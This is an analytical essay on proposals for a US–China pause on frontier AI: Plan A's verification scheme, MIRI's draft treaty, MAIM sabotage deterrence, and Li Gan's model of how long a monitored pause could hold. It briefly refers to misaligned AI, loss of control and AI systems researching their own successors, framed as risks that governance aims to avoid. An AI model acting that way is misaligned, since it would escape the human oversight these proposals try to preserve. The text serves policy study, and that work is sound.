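The other objection is that two governments would share a monopoly over the most important decisions. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan explains in detail how to make compute visible but includes no procedure for making decisions, which leaves it half a deal. This gap matters most when the governments disagree. A disagreement would prolong the pause if both had to consent to raising the ceiling, but it would let a risky practice continue if both had to consent to banning it.

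A reader of AI Futures Project's newsletter thought a US government that believed in superintelligence would not leave something so dangerous in private hands. It would take over the companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The plan's dozens of independent companies might then turn out to be a few state projects. Kokotajlo would guard against a single centre of power by having each country regulate its own companies while all countries verified the results, with no global regulator. Openness would let citizens and smaller states see an abuse but would not give them a way to stop it.

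### What other states would do

The agreement starts with the United States and China and later adds every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Alexander says these other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth they create. He describes them as observers who don't quite vote. He calls their membership "a nice gesture" but considers it unnecessary because no other country could do much with AI.

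That is probably true of training frontier models in 2029, but other states control some things the plan needs. Countries that make chips would have to accept inspectors and sell only to approved buyers. Others would have to host the two powers' data centres. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada. If the agreement broke down, each could then destroy the other's machines without attacking its homeland, an attack that might start a world war. Mongolia and Canada would have good reasons to ask for a vote before agreeing to this arrangement.

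The scenario also confines the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor, since technology that cures cancer might also help someone make a biological weapon. By then the agreement covers factories as well as AI training, and the observers would accept limits on their own economies.

### Would China agree, and would either side stay?

Alexander says the authors spent more time on Chinese consent than on almost anything else. They argue that Chinese leaders share American worries about social disruption and cannot rule out extinction, and that an enforced tie would also suit them because they are losing the AI race. The chip figures support the claim that China is losing, since Chinese companies together owned less computing power than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling.

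But the terms that make the deal attractive to Beijing also require sacrifices from Washington. Plan A devotes much effort to making Chinese consent believable but assumes that the American government will be wise. In late 2026, American consent looked at least as hard to secure, because Trump opposed slowing down. Semafor's *View* compared the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly put aside politics, personal interest and greed.

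An agreement reached in 2029 would also have to last. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal violations but cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the rules as its leaders, technology and relative power change. He adds that verification still depends on trust. Each side has to believe the other's first declaration of its chips and rely on the inspectors, their equipment and whoever settles disputes. Each also has to trust the other not to use inspections for spying.

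Friedman is right that "trustless" is an overstatement, but hostile governments can sometimes keep an agreement while suspecting each other. Alexander recalls that the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last of them in 2023, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. He thinks the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement between the United States and China would collapse. That is the main reason Plan A calls for finishing alignment within about ten years and then letting AI advance, rather than pausing permanently, which is called Plan S. One of Plan A's authors told critics that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better".

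The plan uses "mutually assured compute destruction" to try to give each side a reason to stay in the deal. Each government would hold a kill switch for the data centres its rival had built since the deal, or could destroy them on foreign soil. A government that left would lose its new machines and return to roughly the compute it had in 2029.

The threat would grow stronger as economies came to depend on AI. By 2035 in the scenario, AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, so destroying the data centres would ruin the country that lost them. This would discourage either government from leaving the agreement, but a government that held the switch could also threaten to use it in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan. Hackers who gained control of a switch could do the same damage.

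## A draft treaty that also restricts states outside it

In Plan A, most countries could stay out without doing much harm. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, think that one country outside an agreement could be enough to undo it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would restrict every other state whether or not it signed. The text dates from November 2025 and was published again in conference proceedings in July 2026.

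The drafters estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The treaty therefore has to restrict developers everywhere, including those in states that don't join.

The draft treaty would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years. Plan A would use expert-level AI systems for alignment research. Scher and colleagues call such a plan an irresponsible gamble, because a system good enough to solve the problem might already be misaligned.

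### Limits on training

Article I commits each party not to build superintelligence, and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against non-parties that try to build it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell before training whether a model will reach that level, so Article IV limits the amount of computation used in training. Any unauthorised training run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

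| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports the run first, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, many of which are open-weight and could not be recalled anyway. The limit on further training is meant to prevent major upgrades to them.

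Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. They point out that the naval powers accepted limits in 1922 that forced them to scrap existing warships. The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions, even above 10^24, for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

### Registering and monitoring chips

Article V covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Owners would have to keep such clusters in declared facilities open to inspection. Each government would submit a register of them within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, while smaller clusters would move into monitored buildings and their owners would use them remotely.

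The draft treaty sets its cluster-size threshold at 16 because a cluster that size, running at a realistic speed, takes about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Larger clusters are much faster, so an appendix to the treaty would have governments locate those first.

| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registering clusters of this size |
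|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

The last row doesn't fit the 120-day deadline in Article V. Small clusters are hard to find, so a government that searched in good faith could still miss the deadline by more than a year.

Article VI provides for tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre. This looks practical because few companies are involved. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a large stock, leave the treaty and race ahead.

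Article VII covers what the chips do. Its methods are much like those in Plan A, including inspectors, cameras, network limits and re-running declared work. If inspectors cannot tell whether a group of chips is being used within the rules, the owner has to switch them off. Military and intelligence sites could have lighter physical inspection and more automated checks, though Scher and colleagues admit other members might consider this unfair.

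### Restrictions on research

A limit on computation weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on training methods that would work outside monitored facilities. The technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "prohibited" research, which nobody could fund, teach, publish or host. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

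The MIRI draft would prevent the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A relies on open research. The American precedent for such a restriction is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons design is secret as soon as someone thinks of it. Whether that rule is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine, *The Progressive*, before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for AI would probably raise the question again, and it would affect far more people.

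Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in any member country, with the researcher's own government present, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track where former AI researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. Penalties might have to be severe, and in a footnote they suggest that parties could explore extending the idea of crimes against humanity to anyone who deliberately tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention a gentler precedent, a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

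### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. They would appoint a Director-General to run the technical body. In an emergency the Director-General could change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. The Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

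A member that suspects a secret project can ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection of itself. It seems that either could also block a Council ruling that it had violated the treaty. For checks between these two powers, the draft relies on each government's own intelligence agencies, and the technical body must give those agencies everything it collects.

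Scher and colleagues did not expect either government to sign soon. An appendix gives an example of how the two might reach the treaty gradually. They would first issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test verification methods on each other before the full treaty took effect. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 belongs near the start of this sequence.

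### What a non-party would face

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a state that stayed out. They could sell it other advanced chips only with authorisation. The draft counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The state could still rent AI chips in a member country under monitoring, though members could end that too.

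The chips are also the main reason to join the treaty. But smugglers have evaded American export controls before, and Scher and colleagues think they have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China. Smuggling should be harder under the treaty, because China would help enforce it and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory.

If a non-party still tried to build superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy, trade sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and could appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII would allow any member to take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", such as sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The member would need credible evidence, would have to keep its action proportionate and publish its reasons, and could not use the action to take territory or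 change a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member that wanted to withdraw would have to give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the use of force. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet cyberweapon to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that powerful states will sometimes attack a dangerous programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An air strike on a Russian data centre could start a nuclear war. North Korea, which the draft also discusses, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its programme despite sanctions. The last steps of enforcement would therefore be most credible against weak states, which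 are probably the least likely to train a frontier model.

### A small-group agreement or global governance?

Only two governments would have to agree to start or amend this arrangement, but its restrictions would apply to every state, company and university. Somebody would have to monitor the owner of every cluster above 16 chips, as well as thousands or tens of thousands of researchers.

For one technology, the draft treaty tries to provide strong global governance, in Bostrom's sense, over about 190 states, but not over the United States and China. If China decided to leave, only American pressure could make it surrender its chips, and no institution could force the two to keep cooperating. Their relationship would resemble a Cold War arms-control pact. Bostrom conceded that one dominant superpower would amount to a weak form of global governance. Two acting together are not very different,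 but their governance of other states would last only as long as they agreed with each other.

Scher and colleagues clearly think a halt needs "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". They start with two states because they expect nearly all the others to follow.

### What inspectors could verify

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, asked how two hostile governments could check each other's AI projects. They concluded that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries under inspection. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and most of the technical methods need years of research first. For example, re-running a sample of the work requires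 a data centre that both governments trust, which they call "a tall order". In the meantime, giving inspectors more physical access could often make up for the missing technology. One promising device is a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check its work. They estimate that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

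MIRI produced both this report and the treaty, so they are not independent evidence, but the Oxford report on verification reached a similar conclusion.

Research is harder to verify. Scher (2026) lists 28 possible verification mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* but is uncertain how well they would work together. The hardest problem is data centres that inspectors do not know about. Many useful experiments need so few chips that Scher knows of no reliable way to find every machine that could run them, although testing an idea at full scale takes more hardware and is easier to notice.

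Whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work are ready to use, and Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best at finding hidden projects. One model for a whistleblower programme is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward scheme for people who report financial fraud, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For known laboratories, the paper favours automated review of their code, with human inspectors seeing only what bears on compliance. Challenge inspections are less tested. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand them at short notice, but none ever has. The MIRI treaty would allow up to 20 a year in each country.

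A legal ban would also discourage people from doing the research. Scher guesses, speculatively by his own account, that it would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. This estimate depends on research needing people, who may fear prison or report violations, whereas AI systems that did the research themselves would need only chips.

In 2025, the treaty's drafters thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and they expected to need more invasive checks if that changed. By September 2026, Amodei thought models had become that capable. The draft's claim that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it "today" may therefore have weakened within a year.

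### Deterrence without a treaty

Some strategists think states can restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence.

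The case for deterrence starts from motives that states already have. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, so no rival could accept its assurances. Sabotage is also practical for now, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. The clearest activity to deter would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors.

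Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Researchers led by Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American policy research organisation, objected that the threat might not deter anyone, because a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as a state whose programme is sabotaged. A little algebra shows how serious this is. Let V be what a state expects to gain from completing its project, q the probability that sabotage stops it, and C any further damage that the sabotage does. Halting voluntarily is worth 0. Leaving aside the money spent, carrying on is worth

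(1 − q)V − qC

If the state would lose only its project to sabotage, C is 0 and carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to work. For illustration, if q were 80 per cent, C would have to exceed a quarter of V to deter the state. If q were 50 per cent, C would have to exceed V. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its refusal to negotiate would help rivals justify stronger measures. Both effects would make racing less attractive, but Hendrycks and Khoja also accept that the dispute might escalate.

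David Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI treaty, argued that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, so a rival would notice it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that rivals can follow each other's progress reliably enough in any case. Hendrycks and Khoja say that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that a threat will work when rivals can't tell whether the other side has crossed the line.

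Another difficulty, described in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), is that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Companies are trying to make their security stronger than that. Anthropic gave protecting its model weights from theft as one reason for its delay in November, and each such improvement in security would make MAIM a little less credible.

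MAIM's main advantage over a treaty is that it needs no signatures. But it is designed to deter a state that wants dominance. A company that deployed a misaligned system by mistake might not look like a threat to a foreign government until the system was running. Hendrycks and Khoja do count loss of control among the dangers of a recursion, so the threat of sabotage would cover some of these cases.

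The two approaches also overlap more than their supporters' disputes suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead rivals towards inspections and enforceable agreements. Scher and colleagues include the threat of sabotage and air strikes in their treaty and call this deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement". The two groups disagree mainly about whether the threats or the rules should come first.

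### Would the rest of the world accept it?

A small state that signed the MIRI treaty would have little say over changes to it. Amendments take effect once the United States and China agree on them. Other members may make suggestions and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty is more flexible when few states have to approve changes, that requiring consensus between the two powers makes the limits hard to weaken, and that the Council could admit new members. They say they modelled the Council on the International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 member states. The need for speed is a good argument for emergency powers, which the Director-General already has, but it does not explain why the other members should have no vote on permanent changes.

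Non-parties have an even stronger complaint, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The draft justifies pre-emptive force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, whose text refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In the treaty's defence, a government that built a superintelligence would also be imposing a risk of extinction on everyone else without their consent, but this argument is persuasive only to those who believe the risk is real. A binding Security Council resolution would have a firmer legal basis, though Russia, France or Britain could veto it.

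The terms for joining are also unequal in practice. Members would need approval from both Washington and Beijing to import chipmaking equipment, and the treaty would restrict research on better chips. A country such as India could not build an advanced chip industry without permission from two of its rivals. However, the training limits would also bind the United States and China, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Governments have also penalised non-parties through trade before, in the ozone treaty. But freezing frontier development would leave the two leaders with most of the world's AI chips and the best existing models. The staged plan mentions pooling resources so that countries without their own programmes could benefit, but the treaty's articles don't require sharing.

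The draft would also give governments new powers over their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if somebody is likely to build a controllable superintelligence soon. If not, the new powers would bring much less benefit. Scher's 2026 paper warns that governments could use some of the verification methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and describes whistleblower programmes as among the safest.

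Finally, the world would give up, perhaps for decades, whatever better general-purpose AI could have done for medicine, science and incomes. People could still use today's models and develop specialised ones. Scher and colleagues admit that industry and financial markets would suffer and that the United States would lose its lead. They argue that no government should accept even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore gave a lower figure, and someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand could reasonably reject the treaty.

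Even people who accept the higher figure might prefer a shorter halt, and Scher and colleagues concede that five years could reduce the risk substantially. They would still prepare for a long halt, because world leaders could decide to end it early. But under the Council's rules, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force for everyone by refusing to lift it.

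## How long a two-country pause could hold: a worked model

A two-country halt could also end without either government lifting it, if one secretly resumed work. The other government would then have a limited time to notice and respond, called the response window.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) modelled how long the response window would last. In the main example, an agreement between a leading country and one six months behind could hold voluntarily for about 19 months. After that it would fail even if nobody had cheated, because both countries would have kept adding chips and a secret programme could catch up too quickly.

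Many of the inputs come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation. It puts the American lead over China at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from training on the outputs of American models, and that a halt would slow the supply of both.

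### How the follower catches up

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering, and at 1 they surpass human scientists in every field. The leader pauses at 0. The follower's capability then changes according to this equation:

dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · max(F − F_B, 0)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value when the pause starts |
|---|---|---|
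| F | The leader's capability | 0 |
| F_B | The follower's capability | −0.0585, or six months behind |
| dF_B/dt | The follower's gain in capability per month | 0.0076 |
| a_B | The speed of the follower's own research at the start, if its models were already at 0 | 0.0016 per month |
| e^(γt) | Growth in the follower's research capacity after t months | 1, doubling every 12 months |
| φ(F_B)/φ(0) | How productive the follower's current models make its research, compared with models at 0 | 0.87 |
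| δ | The share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 10.6 per cent |

The first half of the equation is the follower's own research, and the second half is diffusion, which Gan defines as only the knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower. The "max" sets diffusion to zero once the follower has overtaken the leader, since there is then nothing to copy.

At the start, the follower's own research adds about 0.0014 a month and diffusion adds 0.0062, so diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress. At that speed the follower would close the gap in less than eight months, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks because it closes a share of whatever gap is left. Progress near the end therefore depends mostly on the follower's own research, and the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag.

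Growth in compute shortens the time a secret programme would need to catch up. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so research capacity doubles every year. After a 24-month pause, the capability gap would be unchanged, but a secret programme would start with four times the research capacity it would have had at the start of the pause. It would close the gap in 5.74 months.

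### Would both governments agree, and comply?

Gan then asks whether two self-interested governments would join such a pause and keep to it. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each decides whether to pause or to advance in secret. If monitoring exposes a secret programme, the other government chooses whether to restart its own or keep waiting.

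To compare pausing with advancing, Gan gives a country a payoff of 1 for surviving and up to 4 for strategic control, which two advancing countries would split equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if only one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Advancing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff before monitoring costs |
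|---|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the rival responds too late | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. Monitoring can change that only if the threat to restart is credible. In this example it is, because a government that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and 0.6 by waiting.

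Suppose inspectors would expose a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and the response window is w months. The cheating country escapes detection with probability e^(−mw), in which case it gets 3.2. If the inspectors catch it in time, it ends up in a race and gets 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This works out as mw ≥ 0.383, so a shorter window requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and monitoring reduces that gain by 27m. Neither will join if m is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The two limits meet at a window of 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months (using unrounded figures), which Gan calls the critical window.

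| Months since the pause began | Follower's catch-up time in months | What each country has left after paying for enough monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.044 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.699 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost more than the agreement was worth to either country.

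At the minimum level of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. It complies because cheating is no better on average than cooperating. Even the most monitoring both countries would accept would expose a breakout begun on the first day only about half the time. Many governments would want better odds when the other side might gain control of superintelligence, but catching nine in ten such breakouts would take more than three times as much monitoring as both would accept.

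### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Catch-up time needed, in months | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never |

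Matched safety research makes cooperation safer without changing the catch-up time. Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause suggests that it would cut the risk by 32 per cent. In the payoff table, this lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent when both countries pause. Cooperation becomes worth more, so cheating is less tempting and both governments will pay for more monitoring.

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement lasts almost as long as the 36-month pause. By month 31.8, a follower starting a secret programme could not catch up before the leader resumed work on schedule. With monitoring at twice the cost, the countries would need a response window of nearly 14 months but would have only 12, even on the first day. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the last date would fall from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

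An agreement can also aim to make cheating less rewarding. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning. It predicts that verification-based agreements will do well because they make it harder for a cheating country to build a large lead. In Gan's game, if a successful breakout were worth 2.8 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the critical window would fall to about 3.3 months.

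The prospects for a pause are worst when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, because its own research does not slow when diffusion fades. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost, but one would be possible at half that cost. This is a problem for Plan A, which deliberately helps other companies and countries catch up. Plan A's open research might make monitoring cheap enough to compensate, but Gan does not model that.

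Plan A's five-year pause is also longer than Gan's 36 months. If compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's equation would give a catch-up time of just over one month by the end of the five years. For the pause to hold that long, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth as much as in the main example. The comparison is loose because Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts, well above the level at which Gan's example stops.

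Tracking chips would also help a long pause, though Gan does not calculate the effect. Gan lets a cheating follower run its entire normal research programme in secret, but Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A's designers expect inspectors to track 98.5 per cent of the chips. If the follower used all the remaining 1.5 per cent for research, and normally used half its chips that way, it would have 3 per cent of its usual research compute. Because research speed depends on the square root of compute, its own research would run at about 17 per cent of its usual speed. Growth in compute would take about two and a half years to make up the loss, so in a sufficiently long pause the last date would move from month 18.9 to about month 49.

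The two countries could also stop adding chips. The follower's research capacity would then stay the same, and so would its catch-up time, unless better methods shortened it. The MIRI draft treaty would let its council cap chip production, while Plan A would let countries keep building data centres. AI Futures Project warns that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved, which is partly why Plan A would let each side destroy the other's newer machines.

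### When one country slows down alone

Amodei and others want American companies to slow down before any agreement with China. Gan's simulations suggest that this could help a great deal or make the world less safe, depending on how the companies slow down.

The simulations begin with a leader that, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on the capability scale and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. If the follower races too, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent. In the main results, the danger ends for both countries when either reaches 1, perhaps because the winner uses its AI systems to protect everyone. The last column below shows the results if the follower's danger continues instead.

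| What the leader does while the follower races | Global chance of catastrophe | Part from the leader | Part from the follower | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Obeys a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Uses only older models for AI research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
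| Pauses for 12 months and serves customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Spends 5% of compute on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

The second and third rows test two of AI Futures Project's ideas. One is to cap the existential risk that each company may incur, for example at 1 per cent a month, as estimated by outside assessors. The other is to bar companies from using models for AI research until, say, nine months after training. A cap holds the risk steady and lets the length of the delay vary, as Gan (2026) explains in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

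Both rules reduce the risk posed by the leader's own systems, from 75 per cent to 65 under the ceiling and 68 under the age rule. But they slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when its models are most capable. The follower catches up during that time, so the world has two highly capable and dangerous programmes for longer. Under the ceiling, the follower's share of the risk rises from 13 per cent to 47.

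AI Futures Project, by contrast, prefers to delay late in development, arguing that the time is most valuable when the risks are highest and AI systems are clever enough to help with alignment. Both arguments can be right, since a late delay makes the leader safer but also gives the follower its best opportunity. AI Futures Project would also adjust its ceiling as events unfolded, loosening it if China accelerated, whereas Gan tests fixed rules.

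The increase in global risk also depends on the assumption that the first arrival ends the danger. If the follower's danger continues, the ceiling leaves the risk in the table at 99 per cent, the same as in a race, and the age rule lowers it only slightly, to 97 per cent.

Under the main assumption, if the leader alone paused for 12 months and used the time for safety research, the risk would fall to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27 per cent, so the rival's cooperation adds little in the first year. By then the follower would have caught up with a leader that paused alone, but a joint pause could continue, lowering the risk to about 7 per cent after 24 months and 2.3 per cent after 36. But if the follower's danger continues after the leader reaches 1, the 24-month joint pause would leave the risk at 79 per cent.

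### How much the dates depend on the inputs

Month 18.9 is not a forecast of how long any real treaty would last. AI Futures Project offered the 18 months and the 75 per cent "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both. Gan fitted the follower's research speed and diffusion rate to the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, so the 81 per cent is calculated from those figures, not measured.

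The fitted follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, which looks doubtful. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage, which would put China's compute nearer 10 per cent of America's. If China used its chips as efficiently as the United States and still kept pace six months behind, it would rely less on diffusion, and the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months in the variants that Gan ran. The main example may therefore overstate how long cooperation would last.

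Gan also invented the payoffs, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. When Gan replaced the game's catastrophe risks with those from the simulations, a race from the start became so dangerous that a government discovering a breakout would prefer to wait, so it could not credibly threaten to restart. The threat would work only after 6.1 months, when safety research had made a race survivable enough, and by month 10.4 monitoring would cost too much. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent instead of 75, the agreement could barely start at the baseline cost of monitoring, because there would be much less to gain from cooperating.

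Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is itself a strategic victory. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day and met no response would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the top of the scale first, at month 39.6. Cheating would therefore achieve nothing if all that mattered was reaching the top first. The assumption is more plausible if a country could use a temporary lead immediately, for example to disable its rival's data centres.

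The leader could cheat too, and the main example fixes the follower's window for responding at 12 months. That is hard to justify, because the leader's compute is also growing. If the follower's window shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4. Some inputs matter much less; for example, doubling the 18 months of full-speed development to 36 moves the end of cooperation only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

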